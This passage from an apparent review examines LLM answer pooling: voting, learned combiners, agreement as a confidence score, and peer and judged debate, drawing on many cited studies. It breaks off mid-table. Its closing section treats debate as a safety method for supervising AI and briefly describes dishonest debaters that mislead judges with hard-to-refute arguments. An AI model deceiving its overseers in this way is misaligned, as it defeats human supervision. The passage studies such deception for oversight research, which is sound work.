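The exam results rest on only the exam's 35 yes-or-no questions. Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed, so accuracy below 50% is unsurprising. Condorcet's arithmetic predicts that voting will not make answers to such questions more accurate. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also report that reversing the surprisingly popular rule gave 80% accuracy on the exam, and conclude that the rule's signal can favor the wrong answer. But when nearly all the models are wrong, reversing almost any rule based on their answers will do well.

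The questions in a third dataset, Com2Sense, are about whether an everyday scenario makes sense. Voting appeared to lower gpt-oss-120B's accuracy on them from 65.0% to 41.2%. If both numbers are right, then on the questions where the vote was wrong, at least 40% of the model's samples were correct on average. Votes that close should often change with the temperature, but the winning answer changed in only 1.5% of cases on this dataset. An error in reading or scoring the answers seems more likely than a real drop in accuracy.

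The last set contained 100 forecasts of events that took place after the models were trained. Single answers were right 49% to 53% of the time, and no pooling rule did clearly better. Pooling cannot supply relevant information that none of the models has.

The evidence that models make correlated errors is stronger than the evidence about any particular pooling rule. On competition-style problems from the MATH dataset that several models got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Models also agreed on questions with no correct answer. When they were shown 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told to choose A, B, C or D, some pairs of models had a Cohen's kappa as high as 0.35. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what the models' overall letter preferences would produce.

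Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to shared biases in how the models process text. The models might also have followed a simple cue, such as choosing a letter that appeared in the string. Either way, the test shows that models can agree without shared knowledge, but not how much of their agreement on factual questions has the same cause.

### Why voting works in mathematics

Voting has a better record on mathematical problems. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to verifiers, such as code tests or proof checkers, which can discard wrong candidates. Their explanation applies to methods that generate many candidates and keep one that passes.

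*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) describes self-consistency, the standard voting method for reasoning problems, as simple plurality voting, in which the system samples many solutions, extracts their final answers and returns the most common one. Zhang and colleagues credit the original work on self-consistency with substantial gains over a single answer. Plain voting uses no verifier, so something else must explain those gains.

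Whether pooling improves accuracy may well depend on how widely the wrong answers are spread. Different mistakes in a calculation usually lead to different numbers. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that wrong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, were often scattered rather than concentrated on one number. The correct answer can then be the most common one with only a modest share of the samples. A yes-or-no question has only one possible wrong answer, so the correct answer needs more than half the samples to win. In this respect binary questions are the least favourable setting for polling, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable.

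Some of their own measurements seem to suggest that wrong answers are not scattered, but these measurements cover only problems where the vote was wrong. On those problems, the most common wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong answers in MATH and 20% to 63% in AIME. When wrong answers are scattered, the correct one usually wins, so this sample leaves out most such problems. A fair test would measure the spread on every problem, including those the vote got right.

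### Forecasts from 15 models

Douven found that pooling helped, but only with a learned rule for combining the answers. He collected 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and asked 15 models for the probability that each statement would prove true. The models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.4, Gemini Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and none could search the web. The main test used 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, which was after every model's training cutoff. Douven fitted a logistic regression and a small neural network on the 160 earlier questions.

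| Forecast on the 94 questions | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 0.633 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 0.657 |
| Plain mean of 15 models | 0.313 | 0.498 |

Both learned rules had better Brier scores than every individual model, but the individual models were easy to beat. They all scored worse than 0.264, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. The neural network also did worse than always answering 50%. The median of the 15 forecasts scored 0.343, and the log-odds mean scored even worse, as one would expect when the forecasts are overconfident.

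Much of the regression's advantage may come from keeping its forecasts closer to 50%. The plain mean was on the wrong side of 50% on 46 of the 94 questions, and the regression beat it on 46. Moving every forecast toward 50% would produce that pattern, with large gains where the mean was confidently wrong and small losses elsewhere. Douven also searched for a simple formula that imitates the neural network and found σ(Gemini Pro's probability − Claude Haiku's probability). Its output always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and it scored 0.243. Rescaling the plain mean on the same 160 questions would have helped to separate the benefits of calibration and pooling.

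The regression seems to have learned something about which statements were true. Caution alone can't explain its AUROC, because pulling all forecasts toward 50% leaves their order unchanged. With 94 questions, however, the AUROC is uncertain by about 0.11 either way. Douven argues that the regression exploited differences between the models' errors. It gave larger weights to models whose errors were less correlated with the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48), while the weights had almost no relation to accuracy (−0.08). With 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 could still be due to chance.

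The study's clearest finding is that contamination, where a model's training data includes the outcome it is meant to predict, can distort comparisons between models. On the original set of 208 questions, the average forecast of the five small local models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of the ten cloud models. On the 94 uncontaminated questions, the gap was 8.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, while LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. A pooling rule can therefore score well on old questions because the models remember the outcomes.

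The models also did much worse than people who could trade on new information and respond to one another. On the 208 questions, the plain mean scored 0.266, compared with 0.132 for the market price at the latest training cutoff.

### When agreement is a sign of truth

The share of votes for the winning answer can also serve as a confidence score. Ding analysed 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, with 50 samples for each question. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course collected the answers, using questions from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options.

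Agreement was higher when the winning answer was right, but the relationship was weak to moderate. Across models and prompts, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The generally higher correlations on AIME fit the explanation that agreement is more informative when errors are scattered.

On GPQA, agreement was the least useful signal for the largest model, GPT-4.1. It reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when asked to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of the cases where it reached that level of agreement. These models lack the built-in reasoning of current models, so the percentages may not apply to current models, but a smaller check on Claude models showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with itself more than Sonnet 4.6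 did, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% of Sonnet's.

Part of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini kept choosing the same content on only 35% of the questions. Shuffling is an easy way to test whether a model chooses an option for its content or its letter.

Zhang and colleagues used Ding's data to study why wrong answers agree. A model may tend to give the same wrong answer to a question. If it gives that answer 80% of the time, about 80% of 50 independent samples will agree. To see how much this explains, they used other people's samples to estimate how often the model gives each answer to each question, then simulated independent draws. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong votes on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five newer open-weight models,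 including Qwen3.5 122B and Gemma 4 31B, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement.

Preferences that vary from one set of samples to the next could explain the part left over for GPT-4.1, so that part may come from the prompts, which the 53 people wrote for themselves.

Agreement between different models should be stronger evidence if they tend to choose different wrong answers, but they often choose the same ones. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study of more than 350 models in which pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The last column shows the agreement expected by chance, given how often each model chooses each wrong letter.

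| Claude model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The numbers are small, and the result for Opus could be chance. Errors in the answer key would also create this pattern, since good models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. Ding found a few questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled.

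Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models tend to make the same errors. Suppose each model is right on 70% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and they choose evenly among the wrong options, they are both right 49% of the time and give the same wrong answer 3% of the time. An answer they agree on is then right with probability 0.49 / 0.52, or 94%. Suppose instead that each is still right on 70% of questions, but they are both wrong on 20% and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. They are then both right 60% of the time and agree on a wrong answer 12% of the time, so an agreed answer is right with probability 0.60 / 0.72, or 83%. Agreement still raises the probability above 70%, but by about half as much as when the errors are independent.

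Even a weak signal can save computation. In Ding's data, a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

### Looking at the reasoning behind the votes

Counting votes gives the same result for every three-to-two split, whether the minority has a strong argument or made a careless mistake. *DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) tried to use this difference. Five copies of Qwen3.5-27B answered each question in different roles, such as devil's advocate or systematic verifier. When they disagreed, the model rated features of the disagreement, including how much evidence the two sides shared, how strong the minority's argument was and how certain the majority sounded. A logistic regression combined these ratings with the vote share.

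Averaged over four sets of questions, the regression raised AUROC from 0.770 for the vote share alone to 0.802, and lowered ECE from 0.084 to 0.036. Fitting the regression to labelled answers would improve calibration even without the ratings, so the gain in AUROC is better evidence that the ratings help. On science questions from ARC-Challenge, however, the vote share alone had a higher AUROC, at 0.796 against 0.766.

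Jiang also tested teams that mixed in Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC of the vote share rose from 0.798 to 0.881 on TruthfulQA and from 0.647 to 0.675 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. The mixed teams disagreed less often, but their disagreements were more informative.

Sakai and colleagues use a voting method in which uncertain voters delegate part of their vote. They drew 128 answers per question from Qwen3 1.7B and divided them into 16 groups of eight, which serve as the voters. Each group votes for its most common answer but passes part of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. It keeps most of its vote if its eight answers agree and passes on more if they are divided. The receiving groups may pass votes on again, until all the weight is assigned to answers.

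In a simplified version with two camps, they derived exactly when delegation overturns a majority. Let k groups support the majority answer A and m groups the minority answer B, with n = k + m. If each group in a camp keeps a share α of its vote, r = (1 − α)/α is the ratio of what it passes on to what it keeps. If λ is the share of the passed weight that crosses to the other camp, B wins when

n (r_A λ_A − r_B λ_B) > k − m.

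In one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The majority kept 29% of its vote and gave 53% of the rest to the minority, while the minority kept 33% and gave 48% of the rest to the majority, so the right answer won. The majority had reached its answer through unrelated arguments, while the minority's arguments were similar.

On 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, delegation was right 42.2% of the time and majority vote 40.7%. The improvement is too consistent to be chance, but it is small for 128 samples per question. The inequality also doesn't depend on which answer is true. On an engineering question where the groups split evenly between a right and a wrong answer, the groups supporting the wrong answer were more consistent, and delegation chose it.

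With labelled data, a system can learn which answer to trust. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a model to choose among answers from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, using features such as the similarity between answers, their stated confidence and each model's past accuracy. It was 8.1 percentage points more accurate than majority vote and 4.6 points more than the best single model, so majority vote was 3.5 points less accurate than the best model alone. The tests used 200 questions from each of four datasets. Kallem describes drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817, so the results on that dataset need checking.

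Long responses have no single final answer to count. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) lines up five responses to the same prompt and finds the passages they share. A second model judges whether the passages in between mean the same thing. For biographies, the method keeps text that appears in a chosen share of the responses and joins it into a new answer. This raised the fraction of supported facts by up to 31% over an average response. But the method leaves out true details that only one response mentions and keeps any false claim that most responses repeat.

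### Using other models to challenge an answer

Models can also help decide whether to give an answer at all. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) propose two procedures for this in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*. MultiLLMCollab, one of the text-only methods in the software library that Yaldiz and colleagues describe, comes from this paper.

In "Cooperate", a model answers a question and other models write reviews of the answer. A judge model reads the reviews and accepts or rejects the answer. A variant uses a single model, which writes background passages from the viewpoints of several fields and then reviews the answer using each passage in turn.

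In "Compete", other models write passages supporting different answers. The original model then answers the question again after reading each passage separately. If it changes its answer for most of the passages, the system withholds the answer. For example, if the question is when Adam Kalai's birthday is, another model might write a passage that gives 3 July. The original model would probably switch if it had guessed 15 June, but might not if it knew the date.

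Feng and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, LLaMA 2 70B and ChatGPT on four sets of questions. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, one of their procedures made better decisions about when to answer than all 11 alternatives, which included thresholds on token probability and on agreement among samples. Their "Compete" procedure could be too cautious. With ChatGPT on MMLU, 94.7% of the answers Compete let through were right, but only 60.2% of its decisions to answer or abstain were correct, compared with 74.3% for a threshold on agreement.

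Both procedures can fail for reasons that also affect voting. Reviewers that share the original model's misconception may approve a false answer, and "Compete" can accept an error if the model sticks to it.

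## Does debate among models beat a simple vote?

A simple vote counts only final answers, without the reasoning that might show which one is right. Peer debate lets models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Du and colleagues introduced the standard procedure in 2023. Several copies of a model, called agents, first answer a question independently. In each later round, every agent receives the question, its own last response and the other agents' last responses, then writes a new response. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote over the latest answers decides the result.

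Suppose three agents work out 12 + 7 × 3. Two of them add first and answer 57, while the third multiplies first and answers 33. A vote returns 57, which is wrong. In a debate, the first two agents may notice their mistake when they read the third agent's working, but the third may also give in to the other two. Debate beats a vote only if agents correct wrong answers more often than they abandon right ones.

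### Confidence scores from a debate

The simplest confidence score is the share of agents that support the final answer, so an answer that four of five agents give in the last round scores 0.8. This agreement is weaker evidence than the same vote share from repeated sampling, because the agents have read one another's responses.

DiverseAgentEntropy, a 2024 method, also uses how often agents change their answers. Its agents are copies of one model that start from different questions about the same fact and then discuss the original question. An agent that changes its answer often gets less weight. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the weighted final answers. If agents with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 settle on 1975 and an agent with weight 0.2 settles on 1980, the entropy is 0.50 nats.

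ArgLLMs, also from 2024, builds a tree of arguments. A model writes arguments for and against a claim, can add further arguments for and against those, and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. A formula then works from the ends of the tree up to the claim. Under one such formula, DF-QuAD, a claim with starting strength v, support s and opposition a has the final strength

v + (1 − v)(s − a) if s ≥ a, and v − v(a − s) otherwise.

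With v = 0.5, s = 0.8 and a = 0.6, the claim's final score is 0.6. If a counterargument lowers the support s to 0.4, the score falls to 0.4. A reader can see which argument changed the score, but the model assigns the strengths, so the score can be as miscalibrated as any other stated confidence.

### Five agents on seven tests

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much of debate's benefit comes from agents exchanging answers and how much comes from simply having several answers. They gave five agents questions on arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, everyday situations, common sense, and which of two responses is more helpful or less harmful. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with three kinds of debate. In decentralised debate, every agent reads all the others' responses. In sparse debate, each agent reads only some of them, and in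 centralised debate, one agent combines them. Each kind ran for two, three or five rounds. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | One agent | Best debate variant | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.721 | 0.738 | 0.769 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.620 | 0.699 | 0.724 |

The vote won even though the table reports the best of nine debate variants, chosen after the fact, which favours debate. More rounds didn't help. Qwen's average in decentralised debate fell from 0.738 after two rounds to 0.705 after five.

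Qwen's gap comes entirely from an unusually bad debate result on the arithmetic task, which has only 100 questions. The vote got 99% of them right, and two rounds of decentralised debate got 76%. On the other six tasks, the two methods are practically tied, averaging 0.734 for debate and 0.732 for the vote. Llama's gap remains without the arithmetic task, with averages of 0.674 for its best debate variant and 0.697 for the vote.

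Choi and colleagues also ran smaller checks on stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B on two tasks and GPT-4 on four, the vote and the best debate variant scored within about one percentage point of each other. These models, too, are now several generations old.

Part of debate's earlier reputation may come from how researchers extracted the final answers from responses. With the program Du and colleagues used to extract answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.3% with debate and 67.0% with the vote on school mathematics problems. When Choi and colleagues instead told agents to put their answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. A program that misses correct answers can make debate look useful if the agents merely write their answers more clearly in later rounds.

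### Why the expected belief stays the same

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which an agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with probability proportional to its weight. Whenever the agent reads an answer, it adds 1 to that answer's weight.

Suppose an agent gives weight 3 to the right answer and 2 to a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It then reads one answer from a peer with the same belief. The peer is right with probability 0.6, which changes the weights to 4 and 2 and raises the belief to 4/6. The peer is wrong with probability 0.4, which changes the weights to 3 and 3 and lowers the belief to 3/6. The expected belief is

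0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The belief moves after every exchange, but its average doesn't. More generally, if an agent has total weight A and belief p, and reads n answers from agents whose average belief in the right answer is q, its expected new belief is

(A p + n q) / (A + n).

This equals p whenever q = p. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Each answer adds the same weight regardless of the argument behind it, so an agent can't give a good proof more weight. The average belief of the agents whose answers it reads must also equal its own belief. That holds for identical agents that all read one another, but can fail in sparse debate. Suppose four agents sit in a ring, and each reads its own answer and those of its two neighbours. Each starts with a weight of 1 on the correct answer and 1 on the wrong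 one, and only the first agent answers correctly. After one round, the agent opposite the first has a belief of 0.2 in the correct answer, while its neighbours are at 0.4. Because it reads their answers, its belief is expected to rise in the next round.

The theorem is also about a single agent's belief, whereas users care about the final vote. In the same model, take five agents with weights of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. A vote on their first answers is right 68.3% of the time. If all five read those answers and vote again, the second vote is right 66.7% of the time, although their average belief in the right answer is still 0.6. Their second answers all depend on the same first answers, so the agents are more likely to be wrong together, and the vote corrects fewer errors. If the weights were reversed, making the wrong answer more likely, the exchange would raise the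 vote's accuracy by the same amount.

Choi and colleagues describe the agents' measured accuracy as essentially flat across rounds, as the theorem predicts. That is true of most tasks, but Qwen's average accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% in the first debate round to 40.5% in the fifth. On arithmetic, its average was 54.0% after the first exchange, compared with 81.4% for an agent working alone. Neutral mixing of answers wouldn't cause so large a drop, so the theorem doesn't explain Qwen's result on arithmetic, the task that produced its gap. The 512-token limit may have cut some responses short, or the other agents' working may have distracted the model.

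### When a minority has the right answer

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, accept the martingale result as a baseline but argue that real agents can do better if they judge the answers they read. Debate could then fix the answer on questions where at least one agent starts out right but the vote picks a wrong answer. They call the share of such questions recoverable headroom.

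Debate can also find an answer that no agent gave at first, or spoil one that the vote got right. Its gain over the first vote is therefore

gain = H × R + M × I − V × L.

H is the recoverable headroom, and R is the share of the questions in it that debate gets right. M is the share of questions on which no first answer was right, and I is the share of those questions that debate gets right. V is the accuracy of the first vote, and L is the share of the vote's right answers that debate turns into wrong ones.

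Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the vote is right on 60, a minority of models has the right answer on 20, and no model has it on the other 20. If debate recovers half of the minority answers, finds one new answer, and changes 5% of the vote's right answers to wrong ones, it gains 10 + 1 − 3 = 8 questions. If it changes 20% of them, it loses one question (10 + 1 − 12 = −1). These losses matter a great deal when the vote is already accurate, because debate then has many right answers to lose and few to recover.

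This formula is an accounting identity that would hold for any method that revises a vote, but it shows where a gain came from. In one experiment on 300 multiple-choice questions, four variants of Qwen3-4B began with a vote that was right on 217. A minority had the right answer on another 35. Debate recovered 16 of those, found 2 right answers that no model had given at first, and turned 6 right votes wrong, for a total of 229. A similar team built from OLMo 3 7B recovered 16 of 44 minority answers, found 2 new ones and lost 9 that the vote had right. In both teams, most of the gain came from right answers that a minority had already given.

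In Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, ordinary debate among four agents averaged 74.8% across eight sets of questions with Qwen3-4B, while a vote among 20 samples averaged 71.6%. Most of the gap comes from a set of 60 questions labelled "Moral", on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, debate leads by only 0.8 points, 78.3% to 77.5%.

The scores on the moral questions also look unreliable. When Zhao and colleagues reran debate on that subject with five random seeds, it averaged 67.7% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, far from the original 50%. They didn't rerun the vote, so its 30%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, could be just as unrepresentative. With OLMo 3 7B, debate scored 60.1% and the vote 58.2%, but results again varied widely between subjects, which had 60 questions each. These results are compatible with a small advantage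 for debate but don't establish one.

Zhao and colleagues' tests of how agents use arguments are more informative. They kept the question and the available answers fixed and changed only the messages that an agent read. Three messages in favour of the right answer raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%, but that alone shows only that agents follow their peers. In another test, they removed every stated answer from correct and incorrect reasoning and matched the lengths. For both models and both datasets, correct reasoning moved the models toward the right answer more than incorrect reasoning moved them away from it. Debate needs this asymmetry to beat the martingale, but the models often started out wrong, which may have left incorrect reasoning less room to do harm.

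Zhao and colleagues represent this effect as extra votes for an answer. Suppose three agents give a wrong answer, one gives the right answer, and the model initially favours neither. The right answer wins if its supporting evidence is worth over two votes more than the evidence for the wrong answer. This doesn't always happen. On competition mathematics, a minority of OLMo agents had the right answer on 3% to 6% of questions that the vote missed, yet all four teams were slightly less accurate after debate than in their first vote.

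### Agreement on wrong answers

Debate increases agreement much more than accuracy. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-4B, the four agents all gave the same first answer on 66% of questions. After five rounds of debate, they were unanimous on 96%, but the vote's accuracy had risen only from 76.1% to 78.2%. At least 18% of these unanimous answers were therefore wrong.

A confidence score based on final agreement can't separate true answers from false ones well, because nearly every answer gets the maximum score. Even if every group that still disagreed was wrong, the AUROC on these questions would be only about 0.60. Agreement among the agents' first answers doesn't have this limit, so a system that uses agreement as a confidence score should record it before the agents read one another's responses.

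In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) added a control called reflection to separate the effect of reading peers' responses from the effect of thinking again. In this control, agents reread the question and their own last response for the same number of rounds, but never see the others' responses. The researchers tested three copies each of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B on questions with reference answers. The table gives differences in percentage points after three rounds.

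| Model | Accuracy of debate minus first vote | Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.5 | +7.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +1.2 | +3.6 |

Llama's gain in accuracy could be due to chance. The debate also used twelve answers and the first vote only three, so a vote among twelve might have done as well. The increase in unanimous errors is larger and appears in all three models.

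Much of this agreement came from agents in the minority adopting the initial majority's answer. When the agents began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, they settled on the majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. In those cases, debate reaches the same answer as a vote but makes it look better supported.

Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as an effective number of voters. If ρ is the correlation between agents in whether they are right, three agents are worth

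3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. With ρ = 0 they are worth three, with ρ = 0.25 they are worth two, and with ρ = 1 they are worth one. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three debating agents were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters after twelve rounds. Three agents that only reflected were worth between 1.70 and 2.10.

### How a false answer spreads

An agent often seems to choose its new answer before it writes any reasoning. Batra and colleagues examined multiple-choice responses in which an agent had changed its answer. They stopped the agent right after it read the others' messages and made it choose an option. With Qwen, that choice matched the answer it gave after reasoning in 65% of changes during debate, compared with 22% during reflection. The gap was 17 percentage points for Llama and 36 for Gemma. The reasoning an agent writes may therefore be a poor guide to why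 it changed its answer.

When Qwen read a peer's reasoning without its final answer, its odds of choosing the peer's answer over its own rose by a factor of about 3.7, compared with 1.8 when it read only the answer. A persuasive false argument can therefore mislead a model more than a false answer alone.

The label on a message also affects how much weight an agent gives it. Batra and colleagues swapped labels so that a peer's response appeared as the agent's own earlier response, without changing the text. This multiplied the odds in favour of that response by 2 to 4, depending on the model. Moving the text to another place in the prompt had almost no effect. Models show a similar preference for their own answers when they rate their confidence.

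Descriptions of a peer also affected whether models adopted its answer. Changing a peer's stated track record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of adoption by 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Describing the peer as a professor rather than a member of the public had a smaller effect in all three. Trusting a reliable source more is sensible, but the agents could judge reliability only from the description. If a system describes an unreliable agent as reliable, that agent's errors will spread more easily.

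A stronger model can also give up a correct answer to reach agreement with a weaker one. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of different models on finding errors in GPT-4's responses. The models made different mistakes, so a pair would make 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than its better member if someone could always pick the member that was right. Debate aimed at consensus beat both members of a pair whose abilities were similar. In two less evenly matched pairs, it did no better than the stronger member alone. It tended to perform near the average of the two members, because the stronger model abandoned some of its correct judgments.

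Newer models may be less likely to change their answers during debate, at least on matters of opinion. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, set up debates on 50 political and social questions with teams that included three GPT-5.6 models and Qwen3.8-27B. Across the teams, members ended with the option they had first chosen in 92% to 97% of comparisons. These questions have no right answer, so the study doesn't measure whether debate improves accuracy. But if models hardly ever change their answers on factual questions either, a vote after the debate will nearly always match the vote before it.

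Qian's results also suggest that expressed agreement is a poor confidence score, because it would mostly measure the tone of the prompt. Between 71% and 96% of replies reported strong agreement when agents were told to look for common ground, compared with between 10% and 19% when they were told to challenge the other side. The agents' chosen answers changed far less.

### Diversity and confidence

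Choi and colleagues estimated how much debate could gain if agents never abandoned a right answer, using the answer key to lock each agent's response once it was correct. With Qwen2.5-7B, five rounds of decentralised debate then reached an average of 0.829, compared with 0.769 for the vote. The answer key isn't available in practice, so they also tried using the majority answer instead. In one version, agents that agreed with the majority kept their answers, and in another, every agent had a 30% chance of adopting the majority answer. Both improved two-round debate to about 0.763, still slightly below the vote.

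Another approach is to start the debate with more varied answers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, sample ten answers and choose five that differ from one another as much as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

More variety can also hurt. Suppose seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways. Five answers drawn at random would include 3.5 right ones on average, but a selection of five that includes all four distinct answers can have at most two. The agents then have to recognise the right answer rather than rely on its being common. Zhu and colleagues prove that diverse starting answers help, but their proof assumes that having more distinct answers never makes debate less likely to succeed. In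 their ordinary debates, the correlation between initial diversity and the gain from debate was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

In their second change, Zhu and colleagues have each agent state a confidence from 0 to 10 beside its answer. They use reinforcement learning to make these numbers better calibrated and to teach agents to take one another's confidence into account when they revise their answers.

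Return to the agent with weights of 3 and 2, and suppose a right answer from a peer now adds 2 to its weight because the peer is more confident when it is right. A wrong answer still adds 1. The expected belief becomes

0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.63,

so the average belief rises above 0.6. If peers are more confident when they are wrong, and wrong answers add 2 while right ones add 1, it falls to 0.57. Exchanging confidence helps only if higher confidence goes with being right.

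The table averages the eight accuracy scores that Zhu and colleagues report for each model. Two of the eight cover individual subjects that are also part of a broader test, so the averages are only a rough summary.

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 0.726 | 0.681 |
| Ordinary debate | 0.691 | 0.665 |
| Debate with diverse starting answers | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 0.742 | 0.703 |
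| Both changes | 0.751 | 0.706 |

Both changes together beat the vote on all eight scores for each model. Diversity alone was less reliable, scoring about two points below the vote on the full set of MMLU subjects with both models. Zhu and colleagues also trained agents to pick the best answer without rewarding calibrated confidence. With diverse starting answers, those agents averaged 0.731 for Qwen and 0.693 for Llama, so the confidence reward seems to help.

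The comparison with voting is still uneven. In the debate, five agents produce 25 answers over five rounds, but the vote appears to use only five answers from a model without the extra training. A vote among 25 answers from the trained model would show how much of the gain comes from the debate itself.

Zhao and colleagues looked for diversity among the agents as well as their answers. They made hundreds of variants of a model by adding small random changes to its weights, then chose four that tended to answer different practice questions correctly. Over five runs, teams chosen using answer keys beat ordinary debate by 1.5 points with Qwen3-4B and 2.0 with OLMo 3 7B. Teams chosen only by how well their answers matched those of other variants gained about one point. Changing the instructions mattered less. Agents told to verify their answers against their peers' scored 78.2% on average, and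 those told simply to compare and revise scored 78.1%.

Chen and colleagues changed the agents' goal. They ask each of two models to supply evidence the other has missed and to accept the other's correct points, while a program checks that their quotations match the source. One of the models then gives the verdict. This method scored higher than either model alone for two of the three pairs tested, and about the same as the better model for the third. It also reduced invented evidence, overconfident claims and repetition, but a model can still misread a source it quotes accurately.

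## Can a judge find the truth by hearing models argue?

In a judged debate, someone outside the argument decides the answer, whereas in a peer debate the models decide it themselves and can agree on a mistake they share. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed judged debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models each state an answer and take turns making short statements. A judge who knows less than the models then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each does better by exposing the other's errors.

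Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25, and the judge has time to check only one number. Alice must split her total, so she claims 15 primes below 50 and 11 above. Her opponent, Bob, knows that the 15 is right and challenges the 11. She splits the 11 into 6 below 75 and 5 above, and he challenges the 5. Eventually she has to claim that a single number, such as 91, is prime, and the judge can see that it is 7 × 13. They prove that with perfect players, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class that includes many problems with no known quick solution.

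The proposal rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". It holds for the primes because every false total contains a smaller false total, and Bob can always find it. It could fail in several ways:

- The judge may be unable to check the last step, or may reject a sound refutation because it contradicts a prior belief.
- The honest debater may be unable to find the flaw. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes work from 2020 in which dishonest debaters built long, complicated arguments that their opponents couldn't refute concisely.
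- Honesty may take too much computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original scheme can require an honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps. They design versions that avoid this.
- The answer may depend on many weak pieces of evidence, with no single decisive step.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued for different digits by revealing six pixels in total to a judge that could not see the rest. The judge's accuracy was 59.4% when the six pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. Lying was easier when the dishonest program didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance, and the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4%.

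### Debates about a hidden story

In early experiments with human debaters, debates of one or two turns about a long text did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). That paper also tested debates in which people could quote the text and the judge could ask questions, and these significantly improved accuracy.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the main early experiment with language models as debaters. Each question was about a science-fiction story of roughly 7,000 tokens and had one right answer and one plausible wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and defended opposite answers for three rounds. The judge never saw the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. For comparison, some judges questioned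 a single adviser, which defended the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
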